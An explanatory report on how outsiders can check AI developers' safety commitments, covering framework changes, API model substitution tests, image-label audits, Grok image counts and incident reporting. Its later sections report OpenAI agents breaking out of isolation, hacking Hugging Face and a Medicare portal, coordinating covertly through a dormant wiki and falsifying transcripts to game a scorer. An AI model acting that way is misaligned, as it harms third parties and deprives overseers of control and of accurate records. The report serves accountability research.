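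Of 306 changes to existing commitments in the frameworks, 75% weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Under the strict standard, 70% of these weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, so readers of the developers' accounts would get too favourable an impression of the changes.

That comparison is less certain than the overall rate. Under the lenient standard, the two rates are nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Developers therefore seem to describe weakenings more vaguely, but not to omit them much more often. The statistical test also treats changes as independent, although changes in the same revision share a changelog and often a purpose. Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions, but if either result were equally likely in each revision, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

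The study's greatest weakness is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. He designed the rules, knew what he was testing and settled the disputed cases. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass and did all the repeat coding, so their agreement with each other may partly reflect shared biases. Anthropic is also one of the companies studied, and two of its revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. The strict rates for those two revisions, 56% and 67%, are close to the average. This shows no sign of favourable treatment but doesn't rule it out.

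The coders disagreed most about whether a developer had announced a change. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On this question, two other Claude models reached only 0.59 and 0.60 against his codes, below the 0.667 that researchers usually want even for tentative conclusions.

Disagreements of this kind affect the lenient rate much more than the strict one. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell from 67% to 64% and the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. Most of the corrections reclassified silent changes as partially announced, and the strict standard counts both the same way. The finding that most changes aren't fully identified is therefore much firmer than the 30% figure. Zhu has released the material that human coders would need to repeat the work.

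### What the law requires developers to publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers thirty days to justify a material change to their frameworks. The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least once a year. They must send any update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed.

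Zhu argues that developers can satisfy either rule with general statements like those that left a third of the changes in his study only partially announced. For instance, a developer can justify making safeguards "less prescriptive" without listing the safeguards affected. He proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law, but they show no sign of improvement yet.

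The EU rule gives the regulator the documents it needs to do Zhu's comparison itself. The public can do so only while old versions remain available. Anthropic describes four versions of a separate compliance document, dated between December 2025 and July 2026, in its changelog but has withdrawn the first three from the hosting website, so readers can't check the company's description of the changes. Developers also altered the text of nine files in Zhu's collection while keeping the same address or version label, and two of these alterations materially changed a commitment.

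Companies can also report on themselves under the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct with 11 commitments. The Future of Life Institute counts participation as one of its indicators, and the OECD published a comparison of the reports in September 2025. Self-reports add public information, but they don't prove what a company does. If the company in the earlier example filed a report claiming to meet all ten silent indicators, its score would rise from 50% to 83% without anyone checking its claims. Checking them would require a reviewer with access to the company.

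### When a developer seems to break its own rules

A promise to publish something is the easiest kind to check from outside, because publishing nothing breaks it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies committed to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues list six signatories that had not done so, including Mistral. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still recommending that Mistral publish one.

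xAI did publish a framework, in which it committed to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues report that it then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually present such results. They give no reply from xAI. Unless a framework sets a deadline, a company accused of this can answer that the results are still to come.

A published draft of xAI's framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. Whether xAI broke a commitment depends on whether a published draft counts as one. Anyone who compares Grok 4 only with the final framework will miss that it exceeded the draft's cyberattack thresholds.

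A dispute about Anthropic concerns its limits on military use rather than its safety framework, but it includes a reply from the company. According to the Future of Life Institute, journalists pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike during the US campaign against Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but said the use didn't cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. If Anthropic didn't know how the system had been used, it was presumably relying on someone else's word about the human's role, so even the developer was judging adherence indirectly.

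Developers can also avoid a breach by changing the promise first. Meta's framework used to rule out releasing a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. The current version allows release with sufficient safeguards, and Meta discloses this change in its changelog. The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approach certain dangers. A company that continues after such a revision may be keeping its current promise while doing what the earlier one ruled out, so anyone alleging a breach has to establish which version applied at the time.

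California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fine may also discourage developers from making precise commitments, because "we will pause" is easier for a regulator to enforce than "we may consider pausing."

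## Testing developers' products from outside

Anyone who can use a product can test some of the developer's promises about it without relying on the developer's documents. A customer can query a service to see whether it runs the model it advertises, post AI-generated images to see whether they get a label, or count the harmful images that a chatbot has published.

### Whether a service runs the model it names

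Customers learn little from a developer's safety tests if they receive a different model from the one the developer tested. Many customers reach a model through another company that hosts or resells it. That company can save money by quantizing the model (storing its parameters with less numerical precision) or by substituting a smaller one. Either change could affect how the service handles harmful requests.

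A single answer rarely exposes a substitution, because language models choose words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare two collections of answers. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a reference copy of the model. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same character. The difference between the collections is

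D = average matches within the service's answers + average matches within the reference's answers − 2 × average matches between the two.

If the service runs the same model that produced the reference answers, its answers resemble the reference answers as much as they resemble each other, so D is close to zero. If answers match at 12 positions on average within each collection but at only 9 between the two collections, D is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6.

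To check whether chance could explain a D of 6, the tester can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two new piles and recalculate D. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the service differs from the reference. An honest service has about a 5% chance of failing this test.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized and watermarked models. It was much worse at detecting the smallest reduction in precision, from 32 to 16 bits. It detected all complete swaps of one model for another except some between Llama models, where the rate was about 75%.

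In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (access points to one model at one company) for four of Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the parameters of these models, so the researchers could run their own copies for reference. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's versions. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the researchers would expect fewer than one of the 31 to fail by chance. Each audit cost $1 or less.

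A failed test doesn't prove that a company swapped the model. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one was as far from the real Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But that endpoint's answers also varied less than the reference model's, which a wrong randomness setting could cause. A pass doesn't prove honesty either. Together AI disclosed that it quantized models, yet its endpoints passed every test, so either those endpoints weren't quantized or the test missed it. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

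### Cheaper tests and continuous monitoring

Later tests have tried to make cheating harder while sending fewer queries to the service. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that asks the service each question once but collects many answers from the reference model. It scores each answer by how predictable its words are to the reference model, then ranks the service's answer among the others. If the service is running the same model as the reference, these ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest over many questions. The questions can look like ordinary user requests, so a provider has trouble recognizing the tester.

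Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model such as GPT-5. They can compare the service's current outputs with its earlier ones, which shows whether the service has changed but not whether it ran the declared model to begin with.

Some services report the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour and compared these probabilities from one day to the next. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks costs $0.14, compared with $146 for the method from 2024. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked providers about some earlier suspected changes, two said they couldn't share details, and two didn't reply.

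That method works only where the service reveals probabilities, as 23% of reachable endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter did. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid this requirement by looking for prompts where two words are almost tied as the most likely first word of the response. With randomness at its lowest setting, an unchanged model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which only one word appears.

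When a prompt has two equally likely answers, three responses will all match a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed (2 × ½ × ½ × ½). The researchers therefore used up to five prompts per endpoint and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. In a test on deliberately altered models, an altered model scored higher than an unaltered one about 90% of the time.

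Over 23 days of daily checks, 8 of 53 commercial endpoints changed. One change matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog about redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different one. A detected change can therefore be evidence of concealment only if someone has checked that the provider did not announce it.

Customers' tests can also produce false alarms when settings differ. Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another and reported high detection rates with 250 requests per audit. But the test could also reject a service that still ran the right model if its configuration had changed.

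Quantization remains harder to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) finds that detection depends on both the model and the prompts. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which output-based checks did not reliably detect quantized models or partial substitution.

In partial substitution, a provider sends only some requests to the cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers this tactic as well as recognizing and evading test questions. Partial substitution sharply weakens the two-sample test because D is proportional to the square of the share of substituted answers. If swapping every answer gives a D of 6, swapping a random 20% gives 0.2² × 6, or 0.24, so the tester needs many more answers to distinguish the result from chance.

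### Resellers of closed models

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. They compared eight models at each of three resellers with the official versions. They mainly used fingerprinting, which sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the closest match wasn't the advertised model.

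To measure the tools' error rates, the researchers set up three honest endpoints and three dishonest ones.

| Method | Honest services wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Two-sample test | 4.7% | 18.7% |

Correcting the 46% for fingerprinting errors, in the same way as a classifier's flag rate, gives (0.458 − 0.03) / 0.92, or 47%. The correction is small, but it is valid only if the resellers' substitutions are as easy to recognize as the three in the trial.

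Some of the failures are also more suspicious than others. In four of the 11, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one on sale, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A reseller has little reason to make that substitution, so the method may have confused closely related models. The evidence of cheating is stronger at two resellers where the model sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

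Conversely, a reseller may supply the right model in a form that behaves very differently. Fingerprinting identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there and 84% on Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish why.

Testing a developer's safeguards through a reseller can give misleading results. Under one attack meant to bypass those safeguards, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness on the official service and about 0.67 at the resellers. A researcher who used a reseller would have concluded that Google's safeguards were stronger than they were. Zhang and colleagues found 187 academic papers that had used such resellers.

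### Labels on AI images and video

Labels on AI images are supposed to appear automatically, unlike the disclosures that journals ask of authors. The generator attaches a machine-readable marker to the file, and when someone posts the image, the platform reads the marker and shows a label. An outsider can test the whole process by generating images, posting them and counting how many are labeled.

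Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, did this in 2025 with 516 posts on five platforms. Only 169 (33%) received a correct label. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings and said labelling would improve over time.

In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from tools by Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 15 of 105 images (14%). Every platform except Instagram had improved. Google had begun to attach markers more consistently, so some platforms may have improved their rates without changing anything.

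These rates depend on the tester's choice of generators. Suppose a platform labels every image from one company and none from another. It scores 50% if the tester uses equal numbers from each and 90% if nine in ten come from the first company. To estimate the share of all AI images on the platform that it labels, the tester would instead need a random sample of real posts and a way to recognize the unlabelled AI images among them.

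A missing label also doesn't show which company failed. Indicator reported that Meta didn't seem to attach Content Credentials, an industry standard for recording a file's origin, to images from its meta.ai service, although Meta helps lead the group behind the standard. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that Meta AI uses a different metadata field. Instagram recognized some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't. Meta had marked the files, but the other platforms evidently weren't reading that field.

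Platforms can also remove the marker that identifies a video as synthetic. When the Washington Post posted an AI video on eight platforms, all eight removed the marker. Only YouTube added a warning, in the video's description. One video is too few to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that the system can fail on all eight.

Invisible watermarks are harder for outsiders to check, because reading one usually requires the developer's own detector. In August 2026, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of 13 companies and fooled all but one. Text presents the same difficulty, because copying it from a chat window removes any metadata, so the marker has to be in the choice of words.

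The legal position has changed since Indicator's two audits of platforms. DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* describes a duty under the EU's AI Act to disclose synthetic content clearly from 2 August 2026, and a European Commission code of practice on marking and labelling. The audits can serve as a baseline but not as evidence that anyone broke the new rule. The Act places its duties mainly on providers of generators and those who use them to make deepfakes, so a platform that drops a label isn't necessarily the party in breach.

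### Estimating failures from published output

Most chatbots answer in private, but Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, also posts images publicly on the social network X. In late December 2025, users increasingly asked it to undress people in photographs, and outsiders could sample the public images themselves.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok had generated over 11 days up to 9 January 2026, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains. A partly automated analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualized. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH then scaled up this share:

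12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million.

The 12,995 include 101 images, 0.5% of the sample, that likely showed sexualized children, which scales to 23,338.

Because the sample is so large, chance adds little uncertainty to the first figure, which has a 95% interval of about 2.97 to 3.03 million. Classification errors could shift it ten times as far. CCDH's classifier reportedly scored 95% on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses. If that score held across the sample, the true total could range from 2.7 million, if all the errors were false alarms, to 3.3 million, if they were all misses.

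The figure for children is less certain. Chance alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The classification also has to be far more accurate, because wrongly flagging 0.5% of the other images would produce about 100 false cases. The estimate therefore depends on how carefully people checked the flagged images.

Other counts used different definitions and periods. The New York Times (2026) counted only images of women and aimed to be conservative. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) looked for people in minimal attire, which is easier to define than "sexualized". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh.

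| Source | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 11 days to 9 January | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65%, about 3.0 million |
| The New York Times | 9 days | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |

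Women made up 81% of the people in Bouchaud's category, so about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal attire, close to the newspaper's 41%. At Oh's hourly rate, the total over 11 days would be about 1.8 million, well below CCDH's, but a single day may not be typical. Together, the counts leave little doubt that there were more than a million such images, but whether the total was closer to two or three million depends heavily on the definition.

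Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH didn't examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. Yet an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes about 3 million "non-consensual" images. The sample can't support that count of non-consensual images, because some may have shown consenting adults or people who don't exist.

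The failure rate of Grok's safeguards is the share of forbidden requests that Grok fulfilled. The 65% doesn't measure that either, because a sample of published images contains no refusals. If all 3 million images broke the rules, the failure rate would be 75% if Grok had refused another 1 million forbidden requests and 25% if it had refused another 9 million.

X limited the image feature to paying users on 8–9 January. The companies later added technical barriers, blocked the feature where such images are illegal and banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. The sample ended too early to show whether these measures worked. It also didn't cover the separate Grok app, which was reportedly still undressing real people in images after X's 14 January restriction, according to Engadget.

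### When no test fails

Testers who send harmful requests themselves can count how many the service refuses and calculate a failure rate. If they send 300 and the service refuses them all, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of requests, or 1%. The same rule applies when a review of conversations finds no missed violations. A service that failed 1% of the time would still pass all 300 tests with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

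A service that fails on up to 1% of harmful requests could fail as many as 10,000 times a day if it receives a million of them daily. If only 1% of its million daily requests are harmful, it could fail up to 100 times a day. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

Even this bound assumes that the tests resemble real harmful requests. People who want forbidden material rephrase their requests and try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

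The same limit applies to monitoring for changes. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. Even if their method catches every change, this result is compatible with up to 0.43 changes per endpoint per year (3 / 6.9).

A refusal also reveals little about how the developer achieved it. If a chatbot won't explain how to make a weapon, the developer may have tested it thoroughly before release, or may have skipped every promised safety test and merely added a filter for certain words. Checking the process requires internal access, although a single harmful answer shows that a safeguard can fail.

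Providers may also treat known testers differently. Chauvin and colleagues warn that a provider could recognize monitoring queries and give consistent answers only to those, though they think being caught doing this would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Zhang and colleagues didn't contact the resellers during their audit because doing so might have changed how the services behaved. Testing through several ordinary accounts makes special treatment harder but may break the provider's rules.

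Other obstacles may not be aimed at testers. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out the cheapest one-token test there but not on OpenAI's own service. Terms of service may forbid some tests, and a tester who sends hundreds of harmful requests can trigger the provider's misuse classifiers and lose the account. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into non-consensual sexual images. A company that blocks testers may have fewer published failures than one that tolerates them because fewer people could test its products.

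## Incident reports and what they miss

Tests of public products can't show what a developer does with models it hasn't released. Outsiders usually learn about safety failures involving those models only after an incident, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems. Such an incident is strong evidence that some safety practice failed, but it often doesn't reveal which one. The developer may have had no monitoring, or may have ignored an alarm.

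A lack of incidents is harder to interpret. The number that outsiders hear about is

reported incidents = amount of use × incident rate × share noticed × share of those reported.

Suppose a developer's agents carry out 10 million tasks and one in 100,000 leads to an incident, for a total of 100 incidents. If the developer notices 30% of them and reports half of those, the public learns of 15. As with account bans, better monitoring would raise that number even if the agents behaved no worse. A developer with no reports may be safe, or it may be failing to notice incidents or choosing not to report them.

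### What the lists count

Public databases rely heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, and its editors group reports about the same event. The OECD's monitor sorts news articles into incidents, hazards and complementary information. For example, OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) classifies an article about models that misbehave covertly as complementary information because the article reports no actual harm. This is reasonable for a record of harm, but it limits the monitor's use for measuring adherence, since a developer that skips a promised safety test without causing harm will not appear as an incident.

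Legal reporting duties also tend to apply only above a threshold of harm. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although the law also covers other kinds of incident. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure. Because California's deadline depends on when the developer discovers the incident, a developer that monitors poorly has a later deadline.

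Voluntary reports can cover failures that harmed nobody. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of models acting in unexpected or concerning ways. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any employee can flag a case, and the company then decides whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company, have no fixed timetable, so the people with the most reason to want a quick report may wait longest.

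The six reports were already old when they were published. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists several incidents that OpenAI discovered on May 25, 114 days before publication, and one from August 9, 38 days before. Counts for recent months will look too low until the delayed reports are published. If the new framework shortens the delay, the number of published incidents will rise for a while without any change in the models.

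### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies have published accounts, so readers can compare what each could see.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16. The company had detected an intrusion in its own security telemetry and reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events. It could tell that AI agents were responsible but not which model they used. OpenAI later published a technical report giving its account of the timeline, including several earlier signs of trouble.

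| Date | Who noticed | Evidence | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team at OpenAI | Observation of an agent | Agents were exchanging messages and getting forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | OpenAI's on-call staff | Security alert | Agents in a cybersecurity test were misusing an internal server; staff let the test continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI's incident responders | Alert after that server failed | Someone had gained administrator-level control of the server |
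| By July 16 | Hugging Face | Its own security telemetry | AI agents of unknown origin had broken in |
| July 19 | OpenAI | Security alert | Agents in the same kind of test were behaving unexpectedly |
| July 20 | Both companies | Matching entries in their records | The agents were probably OpenAI's |

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the company's agents had stored. Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of an OpenAI server, so it might eventually have traced the attack without help. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on July 21.

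According to OpenAI's report, its alerts worked but its response to them was inadequate. An outsider who knew only about the break-in might have concluded instead that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or didn't act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know at the time how significant the agents' messages were.

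This timeline comes from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed all of it. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, did spend six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour, and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from July 7 to 13. Their scope excluded whether the company had responded properly to its earlier alerts, and they didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their own report, though they state that, apart from the removals they note in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

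Within that scope, they could establish far more than was possible from Hugging Face's logs. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. A victim's logs record what an attacker did on the victim's machines, but usually not why.

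Internal records have weaknesses too. Agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. All the falsifications they saw were small, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer rather than people. Even so, an investigator can't assume a developer's logs are accurate just because no employee has edited them.

### Who noticed the Medicare breach

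In the other case, on June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Neither OpenAI nor the portal's operators noticed at the time. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

OpenAI discovered the breach by reviewing old records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company began this review after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages later tabled in the Australian parliament to show that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review spanning "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

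OpenAI told the government on September 10 by emailing an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the email about 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office found out on September 19, and the public found out on September 24.

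The email came twelve weeks after the breach and at least four weeks after OpenAI had documented it. An August count of publicly known break-ins by AI agents at Australian government sites would have missed this one. At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but that he now thought it better to notify people with partial information.

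Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government's investigation will examine why government systems missed it. Services Australia did have logs, and after the email its staff reviewed them to check that the agent had done only what OpenAI described. Logs can therefore help verify a developer's account of an incident even when nobody would have found the incident in them unprompted.

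Anthropic told the same hearing that it had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the search was to catch such cases. A search with a 90% chance of catching each incident would miss both of two incidents only 1% of the time, but a search with a 20% chance would miss all of 13 incidents more than 5% of the time (0.8¹³). A developer could measure its search's chance of catching an incident by planting known cases in the records.

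Australia's government is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, and both companies told the hearing they would welcome it. A reporting duty would help with incidents that a developer knows about and keeps to itself. In the Medicare case, it could have removed the four-week delay after August 12, but not the eight weeks before that date unless the law also required developers to search their records.

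### What employees know

An outside record can show that an incident happened without showing when the developer found out. That gap mattered in another 2026 case, when OpenAI's agents used a dormant German software wiki as a message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts there and rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, so the activity was easy to recognize once someone looked.

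The edit history couldn't show what OpenAI knew. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published its story. The company denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which doesn't fully answer a claim about executives. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the case similar to ones it had already shared and that the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

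Whistleblowers can thus supply evidence of knowledge and intent that proxies rarely capture. Readers have more trouble judging how reliable that evidence is, because they can't tell how many people Reuters spoke to, how close those people were to the decision or whether they had a grievance. An anonymous claim is much stronger when readers can check part of it against a record, as they could here with the agents' use of the wiki.

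SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers or violations of the law, but only if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices a problem may not be covered. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The number of complaints is a poor measure of adherence, because a developer that staff trust to act on complaints may receive more of them than one where people fear for their jobs.

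### Estimating the incidents on no list

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two lists of incidents to estimate how many incidents are on neither list. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of the fish in the lake.

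Suppose one database has 120 incidents and another has 80, with 30 in both. The first database contains 30 of the second's 80 incidents, or 37.5%. If it contains the same share of all incidents, the total is 120 / 0.375, or

120 × 80 / 30 = 320.

The two databases together hold 170 different incidents (120 + 80 − 30), which leaves 150 of the estimated 320 on neither list. The 95% range for the total is roughly 240 to 390, accounting only for chance.

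The calculation assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Databases that draw on the same news stories violate this assumption. Suppose there are really 1,000 incidents, and 200 of them get wide press coverage.

| | Widely covered (200) | Little or no coverage (800) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first list | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| On the second list | 60 | 20 | 80 |
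| Expected on both | 30 | 0.5 | about 30 |

Each list contains a large share of the well-known incidents and 2.5% of the obscure ones. The formula gives about 320, less than a third of the true total. The range of 240 to 390 also falls short of the true total, because it accounts for chance but not for the lists' shared dependence on the press.

Other problems make the estimate too high. If the databases describe shared incidents so differently that a researcher fails to match 10 of the 30, the estimate rises to 480. It will also be too high if the databases specialize, for example if one mostly collects deepfakes and the other agent failures.

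For break-ins by agents, a better pair of lists would be the incidents that victims noticed themselves and those that developers found in their own records. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of cybersecurity incidents involving its agents. If it asked 100 of them whether they had already noticed the incident, and ten said yes, that would suggest that victims miss about nine such incidents for every one they notice.

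Even those lists wouldn't be independent. Large attacks are easier for both sides to notice, and OpenAI began its review after an attack that the victim had detected. Both effects make the overlap too large, so victims would probably notice fewer than 10% of all incidents. A third list could help researchers detect this dependence and partly correct for it. But more lists can't directly reveal incidents that had no chance of appearing on any of them, such as those whose logs were deleted before anyone searched.

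### Incidents per what

Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI as saying that its six reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs across our models". To calculate the rate, outsiders would need to know how many tasks the agents carried out or how many hours they ran, and they seldom know either.

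Suppose one developer reports 20 incidents in 100 million hours of agent use, and another reports 5 in 10 million. The second reports a quarter as many incidents, but at 2.5 times the rate. If the first developer notices and reports 80% of its incidents and the second only 20%, each actually had 25, and the second's true rate is ten times the first's.

The choice of denominator matters even within one incident. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main period of the attack joined in. The 700 attackers were about 58% of all the agents that used the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so if there were 20,000, the attackers were 3.5% of them. The 90% figure is relevant to what agents do once others recruit them, and the 3.5% figure to how often a test of this kind produces an attacker. An incident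 database would probably count the whole attack as one incident.

Dividing incidents by all of a company's activity can make them look rare. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's review covered two billion runs and that each of 100 affected organizations corresponded to one bad run. The rate would be one in 20 million. That average would mix routine tasks with tests in which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and unintentionally given some agents impossible tasks. It also wouldn't apply to customers, because the reviewed runs were for training and evaluation.

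The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to search training data with classifiers and determine how often similar incidents occurred. Such a search would give the number of both incidents and runs. A full search would be expensive. OpenAI's own review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 specialized chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back only to November 2025. Outsiders could afford to search a random sample, but finding a million clean runs out of two billion would still be consistent with up to about 6,000 break-ins, by the same rule as for tests that find no failures.

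## What happened when other fields checked their proxies

Researchers have compared few proxies for AI safety practices with inspections of the same organizations, so the size of the proxies' errors is mostly unknown. Hospitals, vehicle regulators and tax authorities have more experience with such comparisons, and the inspection wasn't always more accurate than the proxy.

### Hand washing in hospitals

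Health workers should clean their hands at set moments, such as before touching a patient. A hospital can send trained observers to record how often they do. It can also put sensors on alcohol gel dispensers, or divide the amount of gel a ward uses by the number of days its patients spend there. According to *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, many experts regard observation as the gold standard, although people change their behaviour when they know somebody is watching (the Hawthorne effect).

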